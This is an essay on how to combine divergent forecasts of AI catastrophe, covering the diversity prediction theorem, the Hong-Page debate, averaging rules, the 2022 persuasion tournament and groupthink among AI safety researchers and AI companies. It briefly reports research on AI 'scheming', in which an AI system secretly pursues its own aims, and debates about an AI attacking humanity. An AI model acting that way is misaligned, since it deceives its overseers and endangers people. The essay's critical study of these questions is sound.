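The guarantee that the average forecast beats a random pick depends on how one measures error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that it holds under any penalty that rises more and more steeply as the error grows, and that the exact identity holds for one family of measures, the Bregman divergences. Yudkowsky raised this dependence as an objection in a 2007 post, *The Error of Crowds*. Under a penalty of the opposite shape, where a huge mistake is penalized little more than a large one, the average would do worse than a random pick. People facing such a penalty would still listen to others, so he doubted that the algebra explains why people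 should exchange views. People who argue can learn each other's reasons, which an average of their numbers leaves out.

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, concluded that diversity matters just as much as accuracy when a group makes a prediction. The two terms do have equal weight in the equation, but nobody can change one and hold the other still. Suppose a third adviser joins and says 0%. The variance rises from 0.04 to about 0.05, but the average squared error rises from 0.53 to 0.69, and the error of the mean forecast goes up from 0.49 to 0.64. The panel is more diverse and less accurate. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, quotes a lecture in which Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd whose members disagree wildly can be just as mad, provided most of them are far from the truth on the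 same side. (Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right in a later book.)

Adding a forecaster to a panel improves the average forecast only if it moves the average closer to the truth. A panel needs more people like Yudkowsky if AI forecasters as a group underestimate the risk, and more people like LeCun if they overestimate it. It is hard to tell which is the case without already knowing roughly how large the risk is, which is what the panel is meant to estimate.

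Averaging also does nothing about errors that everybody shares. In a set of lecture slides, Page gives the expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts as

B² + V/n + K(n − 1)/n,

where B is the forecasters' common bias, V is the variance of a single forecast, and K is the covariance, which measures how far they tend to err together. Take an invented case with B = 0.2, V = 0.04 and K = 0.03. One forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.08, and a hundred forecasters have 0.07. If their errors were independent, K would be zero and the hundred would get down to 0.0404, but no number of them could get below 0.04, because that part comes from the bias. A hundred people who trained together, read the same essays and want one another's approval may be worth little more than one.

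### Whether diversity beats ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) made the bolder claim that a randomly selected team will beat a team of the best individual performers. The claim concerns the search for solutions, where each member improves the current solution until stuck, then hands it on. The best individuals tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places, while somebody in a mixed team may see a way forward.

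Page lists four conditions. The problem must be too hard for any one person to solve every time. All the candidates must be competent. For any solution short of the best, somebody must be able to improve it. Finally, the team must have more than a handful of members and come from a large pool. Given these conditions, he considers the result as certain as Pythagoras's theorem.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Her illustration has six problem solvers and an unlimited supply of copies of each. A team of fifty chosen by throwing a die will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption can always find the best solution together. A team of the best fifty from 10,000 randomly drawn copies will almost certainly contain only copies of the single best solver, who by assumption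 sometimes gets stuck, and the copies all get stuck in the same place. The first team does better, but a real employer could not hire fifty copies of one applicant. Thompson also found that the theorem is false unless it adds the assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

Hong and Page had supported the theorem with a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a ring and gave each a random value. Each agent searched for higher values using three jump lengths chosen from 1 to 20. A team of ten random agents did better than a team of the ten best agents. Thompson got the same result when she repeated the simulation, but teams she chose to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random team. She attributed the random teams' success to randomness, which often improves computer searches.

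Two philosophical replies defend Hong and Page. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he values her discussion of randomness. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that the dispute depends on how diversity is measured. Thompson, following Hong and Page, compared the agents' jumps position by position, so an agent with jumps 1, 2 and 3 counted as completely different from one with 3, 1 and 2. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, report that most of the benefit comes from the number of different jumps within a team, and that their order matters much less. They also find that diverse teams usually keep their advantage when members sometimes misunderstand one another, although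 its size depends on the problem and on how the team works together.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but think it shows only that diversity can win in some very large groups, which is no guide to choosing a real team. In one version of Hong and Page's simulation, with jumps of up to 12, the random team scored 94.53 out of 100 and the best individuals scored 92.56. When Reijula and Kuorikoski reran it, the random team had every possible jump in nearly half the runs, so it could try everything. The values on the ring were also random, so an expert had no pattern to exploit. After they added a regular staircase of rising values, small teams of the best individuals won on the simpler tasks, and random teams had a slight advantage only when both the team and the task were larger. Romaniega goes further and proves a theorem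 in which ability beats diversity. His result, too, follows mostly from its assumptions, since nobody in his able team ever makes a solution worse and one person in his diverse team does.

Hong and Page's original result seems too fragile to settle who should advise a government. It also requires everyone to agree which of two solutions is better once they have seen both. This assumption is reasonable for a team trying to make an AI system misbehave, because anyone can see when an attack has worked. Such a team probably should include people with unusual methods. But the result doesn't help with p(doom), because nobody can show that 2% is a better estimate than 20%. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), earlier research found that diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, and that ability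 mattered more on difficult technical problems. If so, the case for variety is stronger in forecasting than in the kind of work Hong and Page had in mind, but only to the extent that the forecasters' errors differ.

### How to combine 0.12% and 20%

People who agree to combine their forecasts must still choose a method. In a joint study of sceptical and worried forecasters, the sceptics finished with a typical estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group finished with 20%. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 10%.

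A common alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% to odds of 1 to 4. The square root of 832 times 4 is about 58, so the mean odds are about 1 to 58. This is a probability of about 1.7%, roughly a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the groups understands the situation, the other does not, and you have no idea which one does. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, so the overall risk is about 10%. If you trust one group more, you can give its estimate more weight.

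The argument for the geometric mean is that people often arrive at such small probabilities by multiplying several uncertain guesses, so their errors are better described as factors than as percentage points. If one person's estimate is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, the arithmetic mean is about five times too high, while the geometric mean is correct.

The geometric rule also gives the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each group multiplies its odds by ten, and the combined figure rises to about 15%. With the arithmetic mean, they get 36% if they update first and 53% if they average first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the evidence should also change how much we trust each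 group, because the worried group had considered that evidence more likely. Once the weights change accordingly, both orders give 53%.

Each rule has a fault. A single forecast of zero reduces the geometric result to zero, so Andreessen's forecast would cancel out all the others on Grey and Segerie's list. The arithmetic mean can depend just as heavily on the highest forecast. If nine people say 0.12% and one says 20%, the arithmetic mean is 2.1%, while the geometric rule gives 0.2%. The median, or middle forecast, would be 0.12%, and would stay there even if the tenth person's forecast rose to 99%.

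None of these rules is right when forecasters have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people both start with an estimate of 1%, and each makes an independent discovery that raises their own estimate to 10%. Every rule above gives 10% for the pair, but someone who knew about both discoveries should estimate 55%, so the two need to tell each other what they found.

For AI risk, the arithmetic mean of the two groups' forecasts seems the better choice if the groups hold competing views of how the technology will develop, since averaging those views would produce one that neither group believes. The mean is still only as good as the judgement that both groups deserve equal trust.

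### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether informed people would agree if they had time to argue and a reason to be accurate. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the Institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters among the 169 participants, though her tables of AI forecasts include 88 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, joined teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and good explanations.

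The median forecasts for AI stayed far apart. "Catastrophe" here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
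| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The sceptical participants stressed that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places and people would defend themselves. The worried participants replied that an AI system might have many means of attack and would need to succeed only once.

Part of the gap came from different expectations about when very capable AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as deeply, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was then a little over twice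 the superforecasters', compared with about nine times in the original forecasts for 2100. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the questions changed and fewer than 25 experts answered, but it suggests that some sceptics expected the danger to come later and did not dismiss it.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded the people who best predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. In both groups, the people who were good at this tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. This could mean that the most perceptive people were the least worried, but the scores may also partly reflect how well people already knew one another's views. Superforecasters got higher scores than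 experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

The Institute has since scored some of the shorter-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

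This counts against forecasts of low risk to the extent that they depended on slow progress. It does not show that the experts were right about extinction, since someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it would not kill everyone. Both groups also made the same kind of mistake, so no way of combining their forecasts would have removed it.

### When the disagreement changes what to do

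People who disagree this much may still agree about a particular measure. Suppose it costs C and removes a share r of the risk. If the catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, the measure is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C.

Equivalently, p must exceed C/(r × L). A disagreement about p affects the decision only when this threshold lies between the two estimates.

These examples set L at 10,000 trillion dollars, which values each person now alive at a little over a million dollars and leaves out everyone not yet born. That figure is invented, as are the costs and risk reductions. The first example is a programme of independent tests for powerful AI systems that costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk. It is worth funding if the probability of catastrophe is above a threshold of 0.01%. The sceptics put the probability at 0.12%, which makes the programme worth $120 billion,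 and the worried group puts it at 20%, which makes it worth $20 trillion. Both groups should pay for it, even if they still disagree about the risk.

Suppose a long pause in AI development would remove a fifth of the risk and cost $100 trillion in lost benefits, which is not far short of a year of the world's output. The pause would be worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe were above 5%. It is worth $400 trillion to the worried group, who should support it, and $2.4 trillion to the sceptics, who should oppose it. A government's decision would depend on how it combined the forecasts. It should order the pause if it uses the arithmetic mean of 10%, but not if it uses the geometric result of 1.7%.

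Disagreement about the other quantities can matter as much as disagreement about p. Andreessen thinks delay is very harmful, so his C for a pause would be much larger. Someone who expects a pause to give less careful developers the lead may think r is negative, in which case a higher p makes the pause look worse. This view helps explain why Amodei kept building AI despite his own estimate of the risk.

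The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned roughly this way. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Yet both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded compared with the other risks.

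Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In it, a planner who wants the best for humanity weighs the enormous growth AI might bring against the chance that it causes extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might decide not to build the technology if some risk could not be eliminated. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation shows how much reducing the risk would be worth. Whether a research programme can reduce it is a separate question about r, so a sceptic could accept their model and still reject a particular grant.

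### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

Under this inequality, a large enough L will justify the measure however small p is. Suppose we count future people, and that 10,000 trillion of them could live if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion then saves 10,000 lives on average. Someone could use this reasoning to defend almost any expense, and perhaps mass surveillance or violence. Yudkowsky himself named the problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always make the threat large enough to outweigh your doubt.

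The case for the testing programme does not depend on a trick of this kind, because it counts only people now alive and the sceptics' 0.12% is about one chance in 830. Aviation regulators require airlines to spend large sums to prevent accidents that are far less likely than that on any given flight. A better objection to the programme is that it might not remove 1% of the risk.

The objection is much stronger when p × r is so small that nobody could have evidence for it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and no forecaster has a record that would let us distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. A donor funding a single research project faces the same difficulty even if p is 20%, because the project's effect on the risk may be tiny.

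At that scale, one can usually make an equally plausible case for the opposite choice. A pause might prevent an extinction caused by AI, but it might also delay a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic from killing everyone. A vast L multiplies both effects, so the decision depends on which is larger, and nobody can estimate a difference of one in a trillion.

Arguments from enormous stakes can also favor taking the risk. Growiec and Prettner find one exception to their result, which arises when extra wealth keeps adding to people's well-being without limit. The abundance AI might bring can then be so valuable that it outweighs the loss from extinction, and the planner accepts the gamble, though even this planner would pay a remarkable amount to make it safer. A limit on how much any outcome can be worth would block both the argument for paying any amount to avoid extinction and the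 argument for risking extinction to get rich. But it would also imply that, beyond a certain point, saving another billion lives adds almost no value.

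## How groupthink arises among the worried and the unworried

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that every forecaster shares. People may share an error because they had the same education or lacked the same information, but a group can also create one when its members care more about unity or standing than about testing their beliefs. The psychologist Irving Janis named this groupthink in 1971. People on each side of the AI debate now accuse the other of groupthink, usually without saying which of several different processes they mean.

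### Janis's model and its tests

Janis wanted to know how intelligent, experienced advisers to American presidents made disastrous decisions. He compared several failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that the essential condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Cohesion does harm when the group also has little contact with outsiders, a leader who announces a preference early, no methodical way of comparing options, and members who share a background and an ideology. Stress makes matters worse, especially when the group faces a threat and sees little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

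According to Janis, members of such a group come to believe that it cannot fail and is morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who speaks up. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers few options, never reconsiders the ones it rejected, looks mainly for evidence that supports its choice, and makes no plan for failure.

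The full groupthink model has done badly in research, though many people will recognise in it a committee they have sat on. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) found that no study had tested the whole model and none had produced results that all agreed with it. Most of the support came from investigators who started with a known disaster and looked back for symptoms. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the group reached it badly. Some of the symptoms, such as confidence and a wish to agree, also occur in groups that decide well. One study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that twice as many statements in the official report fitted groupthink as contradicted it, but the researchers admitted that any theory of poor decision-making might have fitted equally well.

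*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found the least support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink. In one study, groups of friends did no worse than groups of strangers. In another, members of the less cohesive groups kept more information to themselves, contrary to Janis's prediction. A statistical summary of nine studies found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although there were signs that personal liking may do harm in large groups. The results for leadership were much more consistent: groups whose leaders pushed their own solution usually proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer facts. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is almost true by definition, because a leader who prevents open discussion has already prevented a full survey of the options.

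Historical comparisons give similar results. Esser describes a 1992 study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated ten political decisions and found that groupthink was associated with faults in a group's structure and procedures, but not with cohesion or stress. A jury in a well-known drug trial met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, apparently because it worked through the evidence methodically. These findings rest on little research. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, and Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reported that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

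Critics of AI safety researchers often mention that the researchers share houses and friends, and critics of AI companies mention the companies' team spirit. On this evidence, neither is much of a sign of groupthink. A better sign would be that a respected figure states the answer before discussion begins, or that nobody has a procedure for checking it.

### How people come to copy conclusions

An information cascade can form without loyalty or a leader. In Zollman's marble example, people drew marbles and announced their conclusions in turn without revealing what they had drawn. Eventually, later speakers had good reason to repeat what they had heard. Such agreement can be worth very little, as a short calculation shows.

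Suppose a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false, and each researcher has a piece of private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They state their conclusions one after another. Anyone whose own evidence exactly balances what they can infer from the others goes by their own. If the first two agree, the third should join them whatever her evidence, because two pieces outweigh one, and everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their conclusions cancel out and the next two start afresh. A pair agrees on the truth with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and on the error with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The first pair to agree decides the matter for everyone who follows, so the chance of a wrong cascade is

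0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155.

Adding people doesn't help when they announce only their conclusions. A group of 101 researchers who do this will be wrong about 15.5% of the time, but if they pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000. An outsider who sees nearly all of them agree should be 84.5% confident that they are right, the same as if only two had spoken and agreed.

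A cascade is fragile if people understand how little evidence it rests on, since a single strong public result can outweigh that evidence. People who mistake a hundred copied opinions for a hundred independent judgements will hold on for much longer. A cascade is also hard to recognise from outside, because people may all act alike either because each has good evidence or because they would have acted that way whatever evidence they had. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) draws on a laboratory experiment designed to separate the two, in which Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv asked participants, before they saw their private evidence, how strong it would have to be to change their choice. For someone in a cascade, no private evidence they could receive would be strong enough.

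### What happens when people who agree talk

The reasons people hear in a discussion depend on who is in the room, so discussion may not prevent cascades, even though it lets people give their reasons as well as their conclusions. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three subjects, which widened the gap between the cities. In the working version of the paper, Sunstein and colleagues add that opinions within each group also became more alike.

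This effect is called group polarisation. The Colorado experiment was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, but psychologists have observed the same effect since the 1960s. One cause is that most of the new arguments people hear in a liberal group favour liberal conclusions. People also want the group to think well of them, and they grow more confident when others agree with them. Sunstein (2009) adds that a group that isolates itself can learn to discredit whatever outsiders say, so that outside views no longer check the polarisation.

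People who separately found evidence for a view can reasonably become more extreme once they compare notes, but they should remember how their group came together. Someone who hears a dozen arguments that catastrophe is likely and one that it isn't, in a room full of people who chose to work on preventing catastrophe, has learned less than they would from the same count in a mixed group. The same is true of someone who hears a dozen arguments for fast progress at a meeting of AI investors.

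### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the information was considered. When every member had read everything, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member knew only a few of the best candidate's merits, while everyone knew the good points of a weaker rival. Together these groups still had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of them chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

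Facts that everyone knows can dominate a group's discussion even when nobody conceals anything. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), because it is missed only if all four leave it out. Groups also tend to treat a fact as more credible when several people mention it.

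Knowledge about AI is scattered in much the same way. An engineer may know how a system behaved in an unpublished test, an economist how slowly hospitals adopt software, and a content moderator how moderating a product's content affects the people who do it. Some people and companies also have reasons not to share what they know. Companies protect trade secrets, and some safety researchers withhold results because they fear helping someone build a more powerful system.

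### Sincere and assigned dissent

Disagreement helps groups bring out hidden facts, even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job applicants, with the decisive facts divided among the members. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong applicant hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even if nobody preferred the best applicant at the start, and better still if somebody did. It made no difference whether one person dissented or all three disagreed. The groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensely and, to some extent, considered facts that only one member knew more fairly.

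This is the best experimental support in this area for keeping several views in a debate. But in the experiments, the members' combined information always contained the right answer, and nobody knows whether that is true of AI risk.

A popular remedy for groupthink is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared three versions of this role with a person who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the advocates, including one who the group knew really held the assigned position. In related work, Nemeth found that people who faced a devil's advocate spent more of their effort thinking of support for what they already believed. In Schulz-Hardt's study of 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than an appointed advocate to stop groups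 from searching only for information that supported their views.

A safety institute should therefore expect less from asking a colleague to play the optimist for an afternoon than from hiring an optimist. Likewise, an AI company should expect less from an official critic who is supposed to drop their objections by launch day than from one who sincerely disagrees. These experiments support Mill's view that opposing arguments should come from people who believe them.

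### False reassurance at Fukushima, false alarm over Iraq

Two official inquiries show how errors of this kind persist when the stakes are high. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that people had caused the disaster and could have foreseen it. Since 2006 both the regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had known that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of power. The company put off protective measures, and the regulator knowingly let it. Both had reasons to avoid the subject, since new requirements might have led to lawsuits or closed existing plants, and would have contradicted what they had told the public about safety. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also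 blamed national habits such as insularity and a reluctance to question authority. Critics answered that blaming a whole culture excuses the people who made the decisions.

American intelligence agencies made the opposite error over Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the agencies' main judgements were overstated or lacked supporting evidence. It blamed "group think", a collective presumption that led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof and play down contrary evidence. The agencies had not used their procedures for challenging such assumptions, which included devil's advocates. The committee also described "layering", a process much like a cascade, in which analysts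 built new assessments on old ones and left out the uncertainty in the originals.

The State Department's intelligence bureau had doubted the claim about a nuclear programme, and specialists at the Department of Energy had doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were meant for enriching uranium. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found Iraq's nuclear work further advanced than the agencies had believed. This counted against the dissenters, and the fear of underestimating Iraq again contributed to the false alarm.

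The political scientist Robert Jervis objected to the committee's diagnosis because groupthink is a theory about small, close groups, and the analysts worked in large, separate agencies. He thought that better analysis would have expressed less certainty but would probably still have concluded that Iraq had weapons, given its past use of them and its evasive behaviour. If he was right, much of the agreement came from shared evidence that happened to be misleading. Neither case looks much like Janis's loyal circle of friends. Shared incentives explain much of the first case, and in the second, much of the agreement came from copying earlier conclusions.

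### The case against the worried

The AI safety field has grown up around a few institutions. Researchers who studied its epistemic culture, the shared habits by which its members decide what they know, found several overlapping communities that sustain one another through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student can join a reading group, get advice and a grant, and start a job without leaving this network. The study explains how the field's beliefs spread but does not settle whether they are true.

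*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes the field's funding and social ties. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism and also Transformer's main funder, had committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and company staff often live, work and date within the same few neighbourhoods. Judging by the experiments on cohesion, these social ties matter less than the funding, since a funder with known opinions is like a leader who announces the answer first.

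The article also describes a paper on research into "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper compares this work with studies of ape language fifty years ago, when hopeful researchers read too much into the apes' signs. It says that a small, overlapping group of people made most of the claims about scheming, and that they already believed very powerful AI was near. The paper treats the danger as serious and calls for better evidence for that reason.

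People inside the field make similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of its experts. Asked about the community's mistakes, nine said it relied too much on theoretical arguments, chiefly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the subject. Eight said the community was too insular, and four said its members did not think enough for themselves. One suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. The question invited criticism, and the interviews were too few and too informal to show how common these opinions are. The interviewer also found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, which is evidence against strong groupthink.

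Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent several years around effective altruism, described how the range of views in such a community could narrow over time. Its members want to do as much good as possible with limited money, and working with people who share their values is efficient because they don't have to argue about basics. Leaders therefore hire and fund people who think as they do. Members admire intelligence, so someone who doubts a leader's decision has to wonder whether they have failed to understand it. Small criticisms are welcome and even earn credit, but deep ones can make the critic look slow or disloyal. People who feel out of place leave, and those who remain agree with each other even more. Cremer said that some members shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding.

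She acknowledged that she based most of this on her own experience between 2015 and 2020. Her firmest figures concern ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in another survey. She allowed that the effective altruists might be correct. The movement may instead attract consequentialists or turn people into them, and the figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

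Criticism in 2026 has focused more on whom the field leaves out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April, argues that the field deliberately excluded the public and has few women or people already harmed by AI. If so, the field may be missing facts that only those people have. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in the article, doubts that a broad popular movement would help. He fears that it would lose sight of existential risk and that many newcomers lack the background to contribute usefully.

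Readers of Transformer replied that the charge of insularity is a few years out of date. Training programmes now advertise to outsiders, most graduates of the best-known one publish at mainstream conferences, and a British government institute has offered academics £15 million in grants. Researchers who think they have only a few years also have a reason to avoid slow journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. But a group that skips outside review will take longer to discover if its timeline is wrong.

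### The case against the unworried

People who are not worried about catastrophe belong to no single movement, so critics have to look for groupthink in particular places, such as AI companies. Staff there often own shares whose value depends on selling the technology. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers avoided projects that they did not expect to pass. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. The researchers' self-censorship and the reviewers' role as "mindguards" both fit Janis's account of groupthink, though salaries and contracts are enough to explain them.

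These are the recollections of former staff at one company. The heads of several AI companies also warn of catastrophe in public, so their staff hear at least some of these warnings. Staff may have the strongest financial motive to hold a narrower belief, that their own company can manage the danger. Some worried people also hold that belief and earn their income from these companies, and three of the 17 interviewees thought the safety community was too close to the companies.

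Investors have their own closed circles. Ben Smith reported in Semafor in April 2025 that Andreessen and other prominent investors had spent years in private group chats that shaped opinion in the technology industry. During an argument over tariffs, not AI, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, called one of the groups worthless, suggested a new one for smart people only, and left, as did several others. Private conversation is not necessarily harmful, but a group will polarise, as the Colorado groups did, if dissenters leave it or if members leave to get away from dissenters. No one has measured whether this has happened to investors' views on AI risk.

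Universities had less money at stake, but for years they made the subject embarrassing. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the way people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Young academics who privately found the arguments persuasive had good reason not to say so, and their silence made the opinion look rarer than it was. The stigma has faded quickly. Applications to one training programme in AI safety rose about twentyfold in three years. Much of that growth must reflect what AI systems can now do, and the new jobs and grants, but some of it may have come from a cascade breaking, as each person who showed interest made it easier for others to do the same.

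Repeated underestimates of AI progress are the most awkward evidence for the unworried to explain. In January 2022 LeCun told an interviewer that no system trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Little more than a year later, language models could correctly answer questions about such situations, although LeCun could reply that answering correctly is not the same as understanding. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's performance on a set of hard mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

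When a group keeps making errors in the same direction, it is reasonable to suspect a shared bias, but that bias need not come from social pressure. Steinhardt's forecasters had a financial reason to be accurate and no obvious reason to please sceptics, so they may have found rapid change hard to imagine. Worried people have also been wrong about AI. Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Jamie Bernardi, one of the 17 safety experts interviewed, argued that the field had originally expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's strongest systems get their abilities from huge amounts of training data.

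The unworried can also point out that they reach the same conclusion by different arguments. Pinker and LeCun argue from the nature of intelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor from the slowness of institutions, and Mitchell from doubts about near-term progress. People who were copying one another would probably give more similar reasons. Worried people can say the same of Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky, who came to the subject at different times and from different kinds of work.

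### Telling groupthink from shared evidence

Anyone accused of groupthink can answer that the group agrees because its members have seen the same evidence. Chemists agree about oxygen for this reason. Worried people say that those who study the arguments for catastrophe tend to find them strong. Unworried people say that those who build and sell AI systems see how often the systems fail. Either could be true even if there were also pressure to conform, since people sometimes copy a correct answer. Proof of groupthink would make a group's agreement weaker evidence for its view without weakening its arguments.

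Researchers have found that the opinions of people's peers predict their own views of AI risk. This alone does not show groupthink, because shared evidence would have the same effect as social pressure. For example, people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety often raise their estimates of the danger, and either their new friends or the new arguments they have heard could explain the change.

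One useful check is to trace a claim back to its original sources. Analysts of Iraq's weapons could have asked how many independent reports supported the many confident assessments. In the AI debate, ten essays that all rely on one company's safety test provide only one piece of evidence about the system. Likewise, if ten market forecasts all assume the same growth rate, they contain only one guess about growth.

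Anonymous surveys can also reveal when people agree in public but not in private. The psychologist Clark McCauley found this pattern in two of Janis's cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, when he reanalysed them. If AI researchers gave noticeably different estimates when no employer, funder or colleague could identify them, that would be good evidence of pressure. Matching answers would be less informative, because people can sincerely believe what their group has taught them.

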